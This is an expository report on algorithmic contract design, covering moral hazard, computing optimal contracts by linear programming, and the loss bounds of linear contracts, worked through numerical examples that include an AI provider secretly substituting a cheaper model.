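# Algorithmic contract design: paying for hidden effort by human and AI agents

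## Hidden effort and payment by outcome

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work the payer cannot watch. Economists call the party who wants the work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The principal sees only how the work turned out, so pay has to depend on that. Before the agent starts, the principal sets a contract, which is a list of payments, one for each result the principal might observe. Algorithmic contract design applies the tools of computer science to this subject. Researchers in the field study how hard it is to compute a good contract, how much a principal loses by using a simple one, how a principal can learn from repeated dealings which contract works, and what changes when the agent is a program.

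*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a hospital group that sends its medical records to an AI provider for summarising. The provider has several models. The best one is accurate but expensive to run, and a smaller one is cheaper but misses things. The hospital group cannot tell from the summaries or the bill which model the provider used, so the provider can save money by secretly running the cheaper one. The auditing research reviewed in the paper found such swaps hard to detect from the responses alone. Providers commonly charge a fixed price per token (a word or a piece of one), as *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, so the bill grows with the length of a summary regardless of its accuracy.

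The provider bears the cost of the better model while the hospital group gets the benefit. This conflict is called moral hazard, and it is much older than AI. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) lists insurance, labour contracts and the delegation of decisions as common cases. A driver with full insurance has little reason to avoid parking on a bad street, and a company can count a salesperson's orders but can't observe the effort behind them.

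### The model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The agent chooses one of n actions, and there are m possible outcomes. Action i costs the agent c_i ≥ 0 and leads to outcome j with probability q_ij. Outcome j brings the principal a reward r_j ≥ 0. In the hospital case, the actions are the models the provider could run, the costs are the computing power each one uses, and the outcomes might be the grades a reviewer gives the summaries. The smallest useful version has two actions and two outcomes. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), for example, a provider routes each task to a costly model or a cheap one, and the task succeeds or fails.

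The principal observes the outcome j but not the action i. A contract is therefore a list t = (t_1, …, t_m) with one payment per outcome. Every payment must satisfy t_j ≥ 0, so the agent never pays the principal. Economists call this rule limited liability.

Five averages follow from these ingredients:

- the expected reward of action i, R_i = Σ_j q_ij r_j;
- the expected payment for action i, T_i = Σ_j q_ij t_j;
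- the agent's utility, T_i − c_i;
- the principal's utility, R_i − T_i;
- the welfare of action i, W_i = R_i − c_i, which is the sum of the two utilities.

The payment cancels out of the last line. Once the agent has picked an action, the contract only divides a fixed amount between the two parties, so it can change that amount only by changing which action the agent picks. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages and are indifferent between getting 1 for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 2.

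The principal announces t, and the agent then takes its best response, the action with the highest T_i − c_i. One action always costs nothing, which represents doing no work or turning the job down. Since payments are never negative, the agent can always get a payoff of at least zero. When several actions are equally good for the agent, it takes the one the principal likes best. This rule favors the principal, but a tiny change in the payments would usually make the agent strictly prefer that action anyway.

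The agent's action is hidden in the sense that the principal cannot make payment depend on it. The principal can still work out which action the agent will take, because it knows the whole table of costs and probabilities and knows that the agent will maximise its own utility. Holmstrom conceded this in a footnote to his own version of the model. But even if the principal predicts that the agent will shirk, it cannot write "no pay for shirking" into the contract, because it can only point to an outcome that honest work might also have produced.

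### A worked example

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), a longer survey by the same three authors, contains a small example that this report uses many times. It has three actions and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

| | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Cost c_i | Expected reward R_i | Welfare W_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
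| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Action 1 could be ignoring the records, action 2 running the cheap model and action 3 running the good one. A reward of 0 shows that the agent ignored the records. A reward of 1 is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so it is evidence that the agent ran the cheap model, but the principal cannot be sure because the good model sometimes produces the same reward.

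Suppose the principal offers the contract t = (0, 1, 3), which pays nothing for the worst outcome, 1 for the middle one and 3 for the best. Action 1 earns the agent nothing and costs nothing. Action 2 earns ½·1 + ½·3 = 2 on average and costs 1, which leaves 1. Action 3 earns 1/6·1 + 5/6·3 = 8/3 on average and costs 2, which leaves 2/3. So the agent chooses action 2. On average, the principal collects 4, pays 2 and keeps 2.

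Action 3 would have been better for the principal and the agent together, with welfare of 4 instead of 3. Moving from action 2 to action 3 raises the chance of the best outcome by 1/3. The best outcome is worth 6 more to the principal than the middle one, so the extra effort brings in 2 on average and costs only 1. But the agent is paid only 2 more for the best outcome than for the middle one, so it doesn't make the extra effort, which would raise its average pay by 2/3, less than the added cost.

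With a bigger prize for the best outcome, t = (0, 1, 4), actions 2 and 3 both leave the agent with 1.5, and the agent breaks the tie in the principal's favor by taking action 3. The principal now collects 6, pays 3.5 and keeps 2.5, which is 0.5 more than under the contract with the smaller prize. To avoid relying on a tie, the principal can pay 4.01 for the best outcome, which makes action 3 strictly better for the agent and costs less than 0.01 extra on average. If the principal instead pays a flat 2 for every outcome, the agent chooses action 1 and the principal is left with −2. Linear programming can find the best contract and show whether any contract beats (0, 1, 4).

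### Why visible effort or fines would end the problem

If the principal could see the action, it would offer 2 for action 3 and nothing for any other action. The agent would accept, since the payment just covers its cost, and the principal would keep 6 − 2 = 4, which is all of the welfare. Holmstrom called this a forcing contract.

If the principal could fine the agent, she would do just as well even with the action hidden. Suppose she pays t_j = r_j − 4 for each outcome j, so t = (−4, −3, 3). This amounts to selling the agent the project for 4 and letting it keep whatever the project produces. Action 1 now leaves the agent with −4 and action 2 with −1, while action 3 earns 2 on average, costs 2 and leaves exactly 0. The agent therefore chooses action 3, and the principal receives 4 whatever the outcome. The same contract works in any setting if the price is set to the highest available welfare.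 Harris and Raviv (1979) had already shown that the principal gains nothing by observing a risk-neutral agent, and the sale explains why, since it already gives her the highest available welfare.

Hardly anyone could sign this contract, because one time in six the agent works as hard as it can and still loses 5. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, note that a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. Economists have two standard ways of ruling out such a sale. Holmstrom made the agent risk-averse, so that it would want extra pay for taking the gamble. Most computer scientists keep the agent risk-neutral and impose limited liability, and this report follows them. In their models, the principal can reward the agent but not punish it, so it often has to pay the agent more than the cost of the work. Under (0, 1, 4), for example,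 the agent receives 1.5 more than its cost.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Computer scientists began studying incentives through auctions, where the problem is hidden information rather than hidden effort. A seller does not know how much each bidder values the item, and bidders will misstate it if they gain by doing so. The designer therefore looks for rules under which bidders do best by being honest. For example, if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid its true value. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design, and Nisan and Ronen founded its algorithmic branch around 2000 with the internet in mind.

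In the basic contract model, the principal needs effort from the agent, and nobody has a secret of this sort to report. The hospital group could ask the provider which model it ran, but the answer would be worthless, since the provider can say "the good one" without penalty, whichever model it ran.

Real cases often involve both problems. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) studies platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a requester posts small tasks and strangers complete them. The requester cannot see how hard a worker tries. Contract design is considerably harder because the requester also doesn't know the worker's type, meaning how costly effort is for that person and how likely it is to lead to good work.

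### Four terms from computer science

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input. Researchers use this as the working definition of "efficient". In the basic model, the input is the table above, with n rows and m columns, plus the costs and rewards. Trying every possibility usually takes more than polynomial time. For example, a principal choosing a team from 30 candidates would have to check about a billion possible teams, and each additional candidate doubles that number.

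A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for all of those problems, which would prove that P = NP. Whether P equals NP is still an open question (The News International, *AI and P vs NP problem*, late November 2026). If finding the best contract is NP-hard, then no fast algorithm can find it in every case unless P = NP.

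A fast algorithm may still get the principal close to the best possible value. Its approximation factor is the worst ratio, over all settings of a given kind, between the best value the principal could get and the value the algorithm delivers. A factor of 2 guarantees the principal at least half the best value in every such setting. The factor also applies to simple contracts, with the value of the best simple contract in place of the algorithm's. A poor factor shows only that some setting goes badly, and results in practice may be much better.

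A principal who does not know the table has to learn by trying contracts and observing the outcomes. Its regret is how much less it earns over all rounds than it would have earned by using the best single contract from the start. If the only candidates in the worked example are (0, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 4), worth 2 and 2.5 a round, a principal who uses the first for 100 rounds before switching permanently to the second has an expected regret of 50. Researchers look for learning methods whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

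### Where the field came from

Economists worked out the hidden-action model in the 1970s. James Mirrlees proposed treating the outcome as a random quantity whose distribution shifts with the agent's effort. The probabilities q_ij now represent that distribution. Holmstrom built on this to show that basing pay on any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off than basing it on the final payoff alone.

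To model an agent choosing its best action, most authors at the time required only that a slight change in effort would not alter the agent's utility. That condition holds at the best action, but it can also hold at an action that is worse than those close to it, or at one that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. Mirrlees showed that the shortcut is not valid in general. Grossman and Hart replaced it in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (*Econometrica*, 1983). They took each action separately and looked for the best way to get the agent to choose it, which is a convex programming problem and can be solved reliably. Modern algorithms for finding the best contract still go action by action.

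Computer scientists took up hidden effort two decades later. *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2006) presented hidden actions as the complement to the private information that algorithmic mechanism design already handled. In its model, a principal has to motivate a team whose efforts combine in complicated ways. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a history of incentive theory, dates the computational branch from that paper. In 2014, Ho and colleagues turned contract design into a learning problem. In their crowdsourcing model, a new worker arrives each round. The requester posts a contract, sees only the quality of the work, and adjusts the contract for the next worker.

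When *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* appeared in 2018, Dütting and colleagues knew of only three lines of decidedly computational work on contracts. Two were those just described, and the third measured a contract's complexity by counting the different payments in it. Their own work started from the observation that the contracts economic theory recommends look nothing like the ones people sign. In one of their examples, with six outcomes, the optimal contract pays the agent about 3.93 for an outcome worth 5 to the principal and nothing for an outcome worth 5.2, so the agent earns more from the less valuable outcome.

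## The optimal contract and how to compute it

An optimal contract is a list of payments that leaves the principal with the most on average, given that the agent will choose its best response. In the notation above, it maximises R_i − T_i, where i is the action the agent picks. Searching over payments directly is awkward because a tiny change in pay can switch the agent to a different action. Among the contracts in the worked example that pay only for the outcome worth 7, a prize of 2 gets action 2 and leaves the principal 3. A slightly higher prize costs more without changing the action, and a slightly lower one makes the agent do nothing. A search in small steps would therefore stop at 2, even though a prize of 3 gets action 3 and leaves the principal 3.5.

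Grossman and Hart's action-by-action method avoids this problem. Suppose the principal has decided that it wants action i. The cheapest payments that get it solve this problem:

- minimise Σ_j q_ij t_j, the expected payment;
- subject to Σ_j q_ij t_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j q_i′j t_j − c_i′ for every other action i′, so that action i is a best response;
- and t_j ≥ 0 for every outcome j, which is limited liability.

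This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. It has m unknown payments and n − 1 constraints comparing action i with the others, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time. The principal solves one such program for each of the n actions, subtracts each minimum payment from that action's expected reward, and picks the action with the largest difference.

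The constraints allow ties, so the agent may be indifferent between the chosen action and another one. This does no harm, because if the other action left the principal more under the same payments, the program for that action would have produced a contract at least that good, and the principal would have picked that action instead.

### Solving the worked example

To induce action 3, the principal minimises the expected payment (1/6)t_2 + (5/6)t_3. The agent prefers action 3 to action 2 if (1/6)t_2 + (5/6)t_3 − 2 ≥ (1/2)t_2 + (1/2)t_3 − 1, which simplifies to t_3 ≥ t_2 + 3. Any payment for the middle outcome therefore raises the required payment for the best outcome by the same amount, so the cheapest choice is t_2 = 0 and t_3 = 3. The agent also prefers action 3 to doing nothing, since it earns 2.5 on average and spends 2.

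For action 2, the agent only has to recover its cost of 1. The contract (0, 2, 0) does this because the middle outcome occurs half the time.

| Action | A cheapest contract | Expected payment | Principal keeps | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 3) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The optimal contract is therefore (0, 0, 3). Action 2 can't yield the principal more than 3, because that is all the welfare it creates. Action 3 creates welfare of 4, and the principal keeps 3.5 of it. The agent has to get the other 0.5 because it could get that much by taking action 2, which still wins the prize half the time and so pays 1.5 on average, at a cost of 1.

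Every linear program has a companion, its dual, which finds the best lower bound on the first program's answer. Here the dual gives each rival action i′ a weight λ_i′ ≥ 0:

- maximise Σ_i′ λ_i′ (c_i − c_i′);
- subject to Σ_i′ λ_i′ (q_ij − q_i′j) ≤ q_ij for every outcome j.

For action 3, the best weights are 5/2 on action 2 and 0 on action 1, which give a bound of 5/2 × (2 − 1) = 2.5. A direct calculation gives the same bound. Since t_3 ≥ t_2 + 3, the expected payment is at least t_2 + 2.5, which is at least 2.5 because t_2 ≥ 0.

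In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues use the linear program to show that, with n actions and m outcomes, some optimal contract has at most n − 1 positive payments. A linear program with a solution has one at a corner, where at least m constraints hold exactly. Only n − 1 of the constraints compare actions, so the others that hold exactly must each set a payment to zero. With three actions and a thousand outcomes, the principal needs at most two positive payments.

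### Which actions a contract can induce

Some actions cannot be induced by any contract, however much the principal pays. Suppose an agent can ignore a task, which costs nothing and always fails; do it quickly, which costs 3 and succeeds half the time; or do it carefully, which costs 4 and always succeeds. An agent that flips a coin between ignoring the task and doing it carefully also succeeds half the time, at an average cost of 2. Under any contract, this agent earns the same average pay as it would from quick work, at a cost that is lower by 1. Either ignoring the task or doing it carefully must therefore be better for the agent than quick work, so no contract can induce quick work. If quick work cost 1.5 instead, a prize of 4 for success would make it the agent's best choice.

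Hermalin and Katz (1991) proved that a contract can induce an action, up to ties, exactly when no mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome distribution at a lower average cost.

The coin-flip argument shows that no contract can induce an action if such a mixture exists. The converse follows from duality, as Duetting and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*. If no contract induces action i, there are weights λ_i′ on the other actions with Σ_i′ λ_i′ (c_i − c_i′) > 0 and, for every outcome j, Σ_i′ λ_i′ (q_ij − q_i′j) ≤ 0. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights describe a mixture of the other actions. The first inequality means that the mixture costs less than action i, and the second means that it produces each outcome at least as often. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the mixture must produce each outcome exactly as often as action i does.

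A contract can therefore always induce the action with the highest welfare. If a mixture of other actions produced the same outcomes at a lower cost, at least one action in it would have higher welfare, which is impossible. But inducing the highest-welfare action may cost the principal more than it is worth to her.

### The likelihood ratio

When the agent can only shirk for free or work at cost c, the principal never needs to pay for more than one outcome. Suppose the task either succeeds or fails, and succeeds with probability π if the agent works and p if it shirks. The smallest prize for success that gets the agent to work is c/(π − p). With a cost of 1 and success rates of 80% and 30%, the prize is 2 and the expected payment is 1.6. If shirking succeeds 60% of the time, the prize rises to 5 and the expected payment to 4, because success is weaker evidence that the agent worked, even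 though the work is no harder.

When there are more outcomes, the principal compares them by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under work divided by its probability under shirking. If an outcome has ratio ℓ > 1, paying for that outcome alone costs c·ℓ/(ℓ − 1) on average. This cost falls towards c as ℓ grows, so the principal should pay only for the outcome with the highest ratio.

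The same rule covers the worked example, where the agent has two real actions plus a free one with its own worthless outcome. The ratio for action 3 against action 2 is (5/6)/(1/2) = 5/3 at the best outcome and 1/3 at the middle one. If the principal starts with the contract (0, 1, 4) and moves the payment for the middle outcome to the best one, keeping action 3's average payment at 3.5, the contract becomes (0, 0, 4.2). Action 2's average payment falls from 2.5 to 2.1. The agent would now prefer action 3 even with a smaller payment for the best outcome, so the principal can cut that payment to 3.

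The tutorial *Contract Theory* (Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) gives an extreme example of the rule. If some outcome occurs only when the agent works, and then with a small probability ε, the principal can pay c/ε for that outcome and nothing for any other, where c is the agent's cost of working. She then keeps all the welfare the work creates. With a cost of 2 and a probability of one in a thousand, the agent would work for nothing 999 times out of 1,000 and collect 2,000 the other time. This contract is optimal only because the agent in the model doesn't mind risk.

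### Lower pay for better outcomes

An outcome can be good evidence of effort without being worth much to the principal, so an optimal contract can pay less for a better outcome. Duetting and colleagues describe a salesperson who can sell 0, 3, 9 or 12 units, each worth 1 to the principal. With no effort, he sells nothing. Some effort costs him 1, and he sells 3 units a third of the time and 12 otherwise. Full effort costs him 2, and he sells 9 units a third of the time and 12 otherwise.

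Selling 12 units is equally likely at both levels of effort, so that outcome doesn't help distinguish them. One optimal contract pays 6 for selling 9 units and nothing for any other outcome, including 12. With full effort, it pays 2 on average and leaves the principal 9. But a salesperson who has sold 12 units would earn more by cancelling three orders. If the principal requires that pay never fall as sales rise, full effort costs her at least 3 on average. She can achieve this minimum by paying 3 for either 9 or 12 units, which leaves her 8.

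Economists often rule out such cases by assuming the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP). It requires that, for any two actions, the likelihood ratio of the costlier action to the cheaper one rises with the value of the outcome. Better results are then always stronger evidence of effort. The property holds in the worked example, and in any setting with two outcomes where costlier actions succeed more often. It fails for the salesperson, because selling 9 units is better evidence of full effort than selling 12.

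MLRP is enough to make paying only for the best outcome optimal when there are two actions and one is free, but not when there are more actions. The previous section's six-outcome contract, which pays nothing for the best outcome, comes from a setting that satisfies MLRP. There the principal wants the third of four actions. The fourth costs 0.2 more but adds 0.1 to the expected reward, so its welfare is lower. It is also the only action that can produce the best outcome, so a large prize for that outcome would lead the agent to choose it over the third. In this case the optimal contract gains the principal very little over a simpler one. If she paid 8.8 for the best outcome and nothing else, the agent would take the fourth action and she would keep about 2.89, compared with 2.95 under the optimal contract.

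Dütting and colleagues prove that paying only for the best outcome is optimal if MLRP holds and welfare rises with the cost of the action. The worked example meets both conditions. MLRP is also sufficient when combined with a form of diminishing returns called the concavity of distribution function property. Roughly, this property requires an action of intermediate cost to do at least as well as a mixture of a less costly and a more costly action with the same average cost. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen quote the economist Bernard Salanié's view that this property has "no clear economic interpretation", and they also consider the assumption of rising welfare too strong.

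### Small errors in the inputs

An optimal contract that pays anything leaves the agent indifferent between the chosen action and some other one. Otherwise the principal could cut the payments a little without changing the agent's choice. This indifference makes the contract sensitive to small errors. Suppose the principal in the worked example believes that action 3 costs 2, but it costs 2.05. Under (0, 0, 3) the agent takes action 2 and the principal keeps 2.5 instead of 3.5, so a 2.5% error in one cost reduces her earnings by more than a quarter.

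She can protect herself by paying a little more than the program's solution. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies agents that may choose any action within δ of the best one, with the principal planning for the choice that is worst for her. The most she can guarantee herself falls continuously as δ grows and approaches the ordinary optimum as δ shrinks to zero. In the worked example, raising the prize from 3 to 3.3 makes action 3 better for the agent than action 2 by 0.1 and leaves the principal 3.25. A contract close to the optimal one can therefore be much safer, as long as the principal knows roughly how large the agent's errors might be.

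*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) gives a method for setting payments when the agent's costs are uncertain. The principal computes the optimal contract for her best guess of the costs, then adds a small share of her remaining profit to every payment. The agent then loses some of its own pay if it switches to an action that is worse for her, so a small error in the costs can't lead it to an action that greatly reduces her profit. If no cost is off by more than d, and the principal can earn at most 1, a share of √(2d) limits her loss to 2√(2d), compared with what she would have earned had her guess been right. For d = 0.0002, the share is 2% and she loses at most 0.04. In the worked example, a 10% share turns (0, 0, 3) into (0, 0.1, 3.4). The agent then takes action 3 whether it costs 2 or 2.05, and the principal keeps 3.15.

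### What the principal has to know

To write down the linear programs, the principal needs to know the cost of every action and the probability of every outcome under each action. A hospital group would have to know what each of the provider's models costs to run and how often each would earn each grade, information the provider has little reason to share.

The most the principal can keep depends on the distribution of rewards as well as their averages. Suppose the costs and expected rewards are those of the worked example, but action 2 always brings in 4 and action 3 always brings in 6. The reward then reveals the action, so the principal can pay 2 for a reward of 6 and keep 4. Now suppose instead that every reward is either 0 or 7, and that action 2 earns the 7 with probability 4/7 and action 3 with probability 6/7. The smallest prize for a 7 that induces action 3 is 3.5, which costs 3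 on average, so she can keep at most 3. In the original example, she can keep at most 3.5.

The last version adds noise to the worked example by replacing each reward of 1 with a 7 one time in seven and a 0 otherwise. Grossman and Hart proved that adding noise to the outcomes in this way never makes an action cheaper to induce.

The list of outcomes can be too long to write down. In the tutorial, a website owner hires a marketing agent to attract several types of visitor, and each combination of types is a separate outcome. With 20 types there are more than a million combinations, and the owner needs to know the probability of each one under every action the agent could take. The need for so much information is one reason researchers turned to linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the reward.

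## Linear contracts and what they lose

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the reward, with α between 0 and 1, so the payment for outcome j is t_j = αr_j. A salesperson on a 10% commission has such a contract. The share determines every payment, whereas a general contract needs a separate number for each outcome. A flat fee also needs only one number, but the agent gets it whatever happens and so has no reason to work. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum if the reward reaches some level and nothing otherwise. The optimal contract in the worked example, (0, 0, 3), is a threshold bonus, while a linear contract with α = 1/2 would pay (0, 0.5, 3.5).

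### Tasks that succeed or fail

If a task can only succeed or fail, and failure is worth nothing to the principal, she loses nothing by using a linear contract. Suppose she pays s for success and f for failure. An action that succeeds with probability p earns the agent f + p(s − f) on average, so the agent's choice depends only on s − f. If she instead pays s − f for success and nothing for failure, the agent makes the same choice and she saves f. The new contract is linear because any payment for success alone is a share of the reward. If she paid more for failure than for success, the agent would succeed no more often than it would unpaid, so paying nothing would be at least as good for her. *One Action Too Many* (2025) uses this replacement for teams of agents.

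When failure is worth something, a linear contract can leave the principal with less than a bonus would. Dütting and Talgam-Cohen give an example in which a free action always brings in 1 and another action, which costs the agent 4/3, always brings in 3. If the principal pays a bonus of 4/3 when the outcome is 3, she keeps 5/3. A linear contract would also pay the agent a share of the 1 it can produce for free, so the agent needs a share of 2/3 to choose the costly action, and the principal keeps only 1. She could avoid the loss by paying 2/3 of the amount above 1.

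### Finding the best share

Under a linear contract, action i gives the agent αR_i − c_i on average. Plotted against α, this is a straight line that starts at −c_i, rises with slope R_i and reaches the action's welfare at α = 1. The agent picks the action with the highest line at the offered α. The highest points form the upper envelope of the lines, and Dütting and colleagues base their analysis of linear contracts on it.

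In the worked example, the lines are 0 for action 1, 4α − 1 for action 2 and 6α − 2 for action 3. The second line crosses the first at α = 1/4, and the third crosses the second at α = 1/2.

| Share α | Agent's choice | Agent keeps | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | action 2 | 0 | 3 |
| just below 1/2 | action 2 | almost 1 | just over 2 |
| 1/2 | action 3 | 1 | 3 |
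| 1 | action 3 | 4 | 0 |

The principal keeps (1 − α)R_i. Giving the agent a larger share only costs her money if the agent's action stays the same, so the best share is always one at which the agent switches actions. Here she gets 3 at either switching point, but 3.5 under the optimal contract. A share of one half costs her more than the optimal contract because it pays 0.5 for the middle outcome, which is evidence that the agent ran the cheap model.

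The table also shows that offering slightly too much is safer than offering slightly too little. A share of 0.51 leaves the principal 2.94, while a share of 0.49 leaves her 2.04. This asymmetry makes α easier to learn from data than a general contract, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) studies how much data that takes.

The agent switches from one action to the next when α equals the extra cost divided by the extra expected reward. As α rises, the agent moves to actions with higher rewards, higher costs and higher welfare. Some actions are not the agent's best choice at any α. If three actions bring in 1, 3 and 6 and cost 0, 1 and 2, the agent jumps from the first to the third at α = 2/5 and never takes the second. A general contract could get the agent to take the second action by paying a little over 1 for a reward of 3 and nothing for any other reward.

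Only the averages R_i and c_i enter these calculations. The best linear contract therefore earns 3 in the worked example and in both of the previous section's variants of it, while the optimal contract earns 4 when the reward reveals the action and 3 when every reward is 0 or 7. With the averages fixed, the quality of the evidence about the agent's action doesn't affect what a linear contract earns. For the same reason, a principal who knows only the averages and wants the best guarantee against every possible distribution should choose a linear contract, as Dütting and colleagues prove.

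### Bounds on the loss

Dütting and colleagues also measured how far the best linear contract can fall short of the optimal one. They found three bounds on the ratio between the two:

- With n actions, the ratio is at most n.
- If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the ratio is at most of order log H.
- If the highest cost is C times the lowest, leaving out free actions, the ratio is at most of order log C.

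All three bounds hold at once, so a linear contract can do very badly only if there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously. The first bound is exact, and the other two cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

To prove the first bound, we number the actions on the envelope from 1 to N in the order they appear as α rises, and let L be the most the principal can earn with any share. At the switching point α_k, the agent is indifferent between actions k − 1 and k, so the principal gets the whole increase in welfare from moving to action k. That increase is at most her total payoff from action k, (1 − α_k)R_k, which is at most L. Action 1 is free, so its welfare is what she earns with a share of 0, which is also at most L. The welfare of action N is the sum of these N amounts, so it is at most N·L. With α = 1, the agent would collect all the welfare and choose the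 action that creates the most, so action N has the highest welfare. No contract can leave the principal more than that, and N is at most n, so she can earn at most n·L.

In the worked example, welfare rises from 0 to 3 to 4, so the steps are 3 and 1, and L is 3. The principal is far from the worst case because the second step is small.

To prove the bound in H, Dütting and colleagues group actions whose expected rewards are within a factor of 2 of each other. Treating each group as a single action loosens the bound by a factor of 2. If every expected reward lies between 1 and 1,000, ten groups are enough, so the ratio is at most 20 even with a million actions.

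### The worst case in numbers

For the ratio to reach n, every step up the envelope has to add almost L to welfare. The principal must then earn almost nothing just before each switch and L just after it. This requires each action's expected reward to be many times the one before. Dütting and colleagues call their example of this the equal-revenue setting. For a small number ε, it sets R_i = 1/ε^(i−1) and c_i = R_i − i + ε(i − 1), so the welfare of action i is i − ε(i − 1). Each action produces its own distinct reward with certainty, so the principal can tell from the outcome what the agent did. With four actions and ε = 1/100, the numbers are as follows.

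| Action | Reward | Cost | Welfare | Smallest share that induces it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01 | 1.99 | 99% | 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 9,997.02 | 2.98 | 99.99% | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 999,996.03 | 3.97 | 99.9999% | 1 |

Action 4 brings in 990,000 more than action 3 and costs 989,999.01 more, so the agent needs 99.9999% of the extra reward to choose it. A linear contract must pay that percentage of the whole reward, which leaves the agent 2.97 after its cost and the principal 1. A general contract can pay 999,996.03 for a reward of 1,000,000 and nothing for any other outcome. This just covers the agent's cost and leaves the principal 3.97. With n actions and a smaller ε, the principal keeps almost n under the general contract but still only 1 under any linear one.

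Having few outcomes does not limit the loss from a linear contract. Dütting and colleagues get the same ratio with three outcomes by replacing each guaranteed reward with a chance of the largest one. They then add a slightly better outcome that only the last action can produce, and only with a small probability δ. As in the tutorial's example in the previous section, the optimal contract pays only for the rare outcome. With four actions and δ = 1/1,000, it pays almost a billion for an outcome worth about a million. In this version, the linear contract looks bad mainly by comparison with a contract that hardly anyone would offer.

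Other simple contracts have the same weakness. Threshold bonuses, for example, belong to the class of contracts in which pay never falls as results improve. Dütting and colleagues show that even the best contract in this class can earn the principal only 1/(n − 1) as much as the optimal contract. In their example, the principal wants to pay a large sum for the second-best outcome. If she must pay at least as much for the best outcome, the agent chooses a costly action that always produces the best outcome but creates almost no welfare. Assuming the monotone likelihood ratio property does not rule out any of these examples.

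### How realistic the worst case is

Dütting and Talgam-Cohen call settings of this kind "pathological". In the table above, the best action has a margin of about four parts in a million, and a cost increase of 0.001% would eliminate its welfare. The optimal contract's advantage depends on the principal knowing the cost almost exactly and on the agent always taking its best response. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) shows that if the agent will accept an action slightly short of its best, some linear contract earns the principal a fixed fraction of the highest welfare, however many actions there are. The fraction depends only on how large a shortfall the agent will accept.

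But the loss can be substantial with less extreme numbers. With ε = 1/2, the four rewards are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the costs are 0, 0.5, 2 and 5.5. The best linear contract still earns the principal 1, while a general contract earns 2.5. It is easy to imagine real work whose costs rise this steeply with results, and the last action has a margin of about 31% of its reward. A principal who can identify the action from the outcome should therefore consider other contracts before paying a share of the reward.

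### When the agent's cost is uncertain

In all these examples the principal knows the agent's costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear contracts are popular because they are robust, but suspected that no traditional model with known probabilities could show this effectively. Alon, Dütting and colleagues study such a model in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2022). Each action takes a known amount of effort, but only the agent knows its own cost per unit of effort. The principal knows the distribution of that cost and may offer a menu of contracts for the agent to choose from.

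Suppose that action 2 in the worked example takes one unit of effort and action 3 takes two. The cost of a unit, previously 1, is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. Under a half share, the agent takes action 3 if its unit cost is below 1, takes action 2 if it is between 1 and 2, and otherwise does nothing. The principal keeps 3, 2 and 0 in these cases, so she averages 1.25. Under (0, 0, 3), the best contract when the cost was known, she averages about 1.19. Alon and colleagues prove that no menu of contracts beats the best linear contract when the unit cost is uniformly distributed from zero to a high enough maximum, as it is here.

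The half share works so well here because it leads the agent to choose the action the principal would want. To get more effort from an agent with unit cost c, she has to raise the pay on offer, and every agent with a lower cost collects the increase too. With this distribution, that makes effort twice as expensive for her as for the agent. An agent on a half share compares its cost with half the reward, so it also behaves as if effort cost twice as much.

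For other distributions that start at zero and never make a higher cost more likely than a lower one, the best linear contract earns the principal at least half as much as the best menu and at least a quarter of the highest possible welfare. These fractions do not shrink as the number of actions grows. The best menu may need a very large number of contracts even when there are few outcomes, and the principal may earn less from it if some agents' costs fall.

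If the lowest possible cost is above zero, the guarantee also requires that agents with costs near the minimum do not create most of the welfare. For example, if higher costs are never more likely than lower ones, and agents with up to three times the minimum cost account for at most a third of the welfare, the best linear contract earns at least a ninth of the total welfare. A wide range of costs is not enough by itself. Alon and colleagues spread the unit cost evenly between 1 and an arbitrarily high limit, and choose rewards like those in the equal-revenue setting, so that only agents with costs just above 1 can do anything worthwhile. The loss again grows in proportion to n.

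A little uncertainty about the unit cost also gives only a weak guarantee. If the unit cost is 1 with probability 90% and otherwise uniform between 0 and 2, the bound is a factor of 76 against the highest welfare. The ordinary bound of n, the number of actions, is better when there are fewer than 76 actions.

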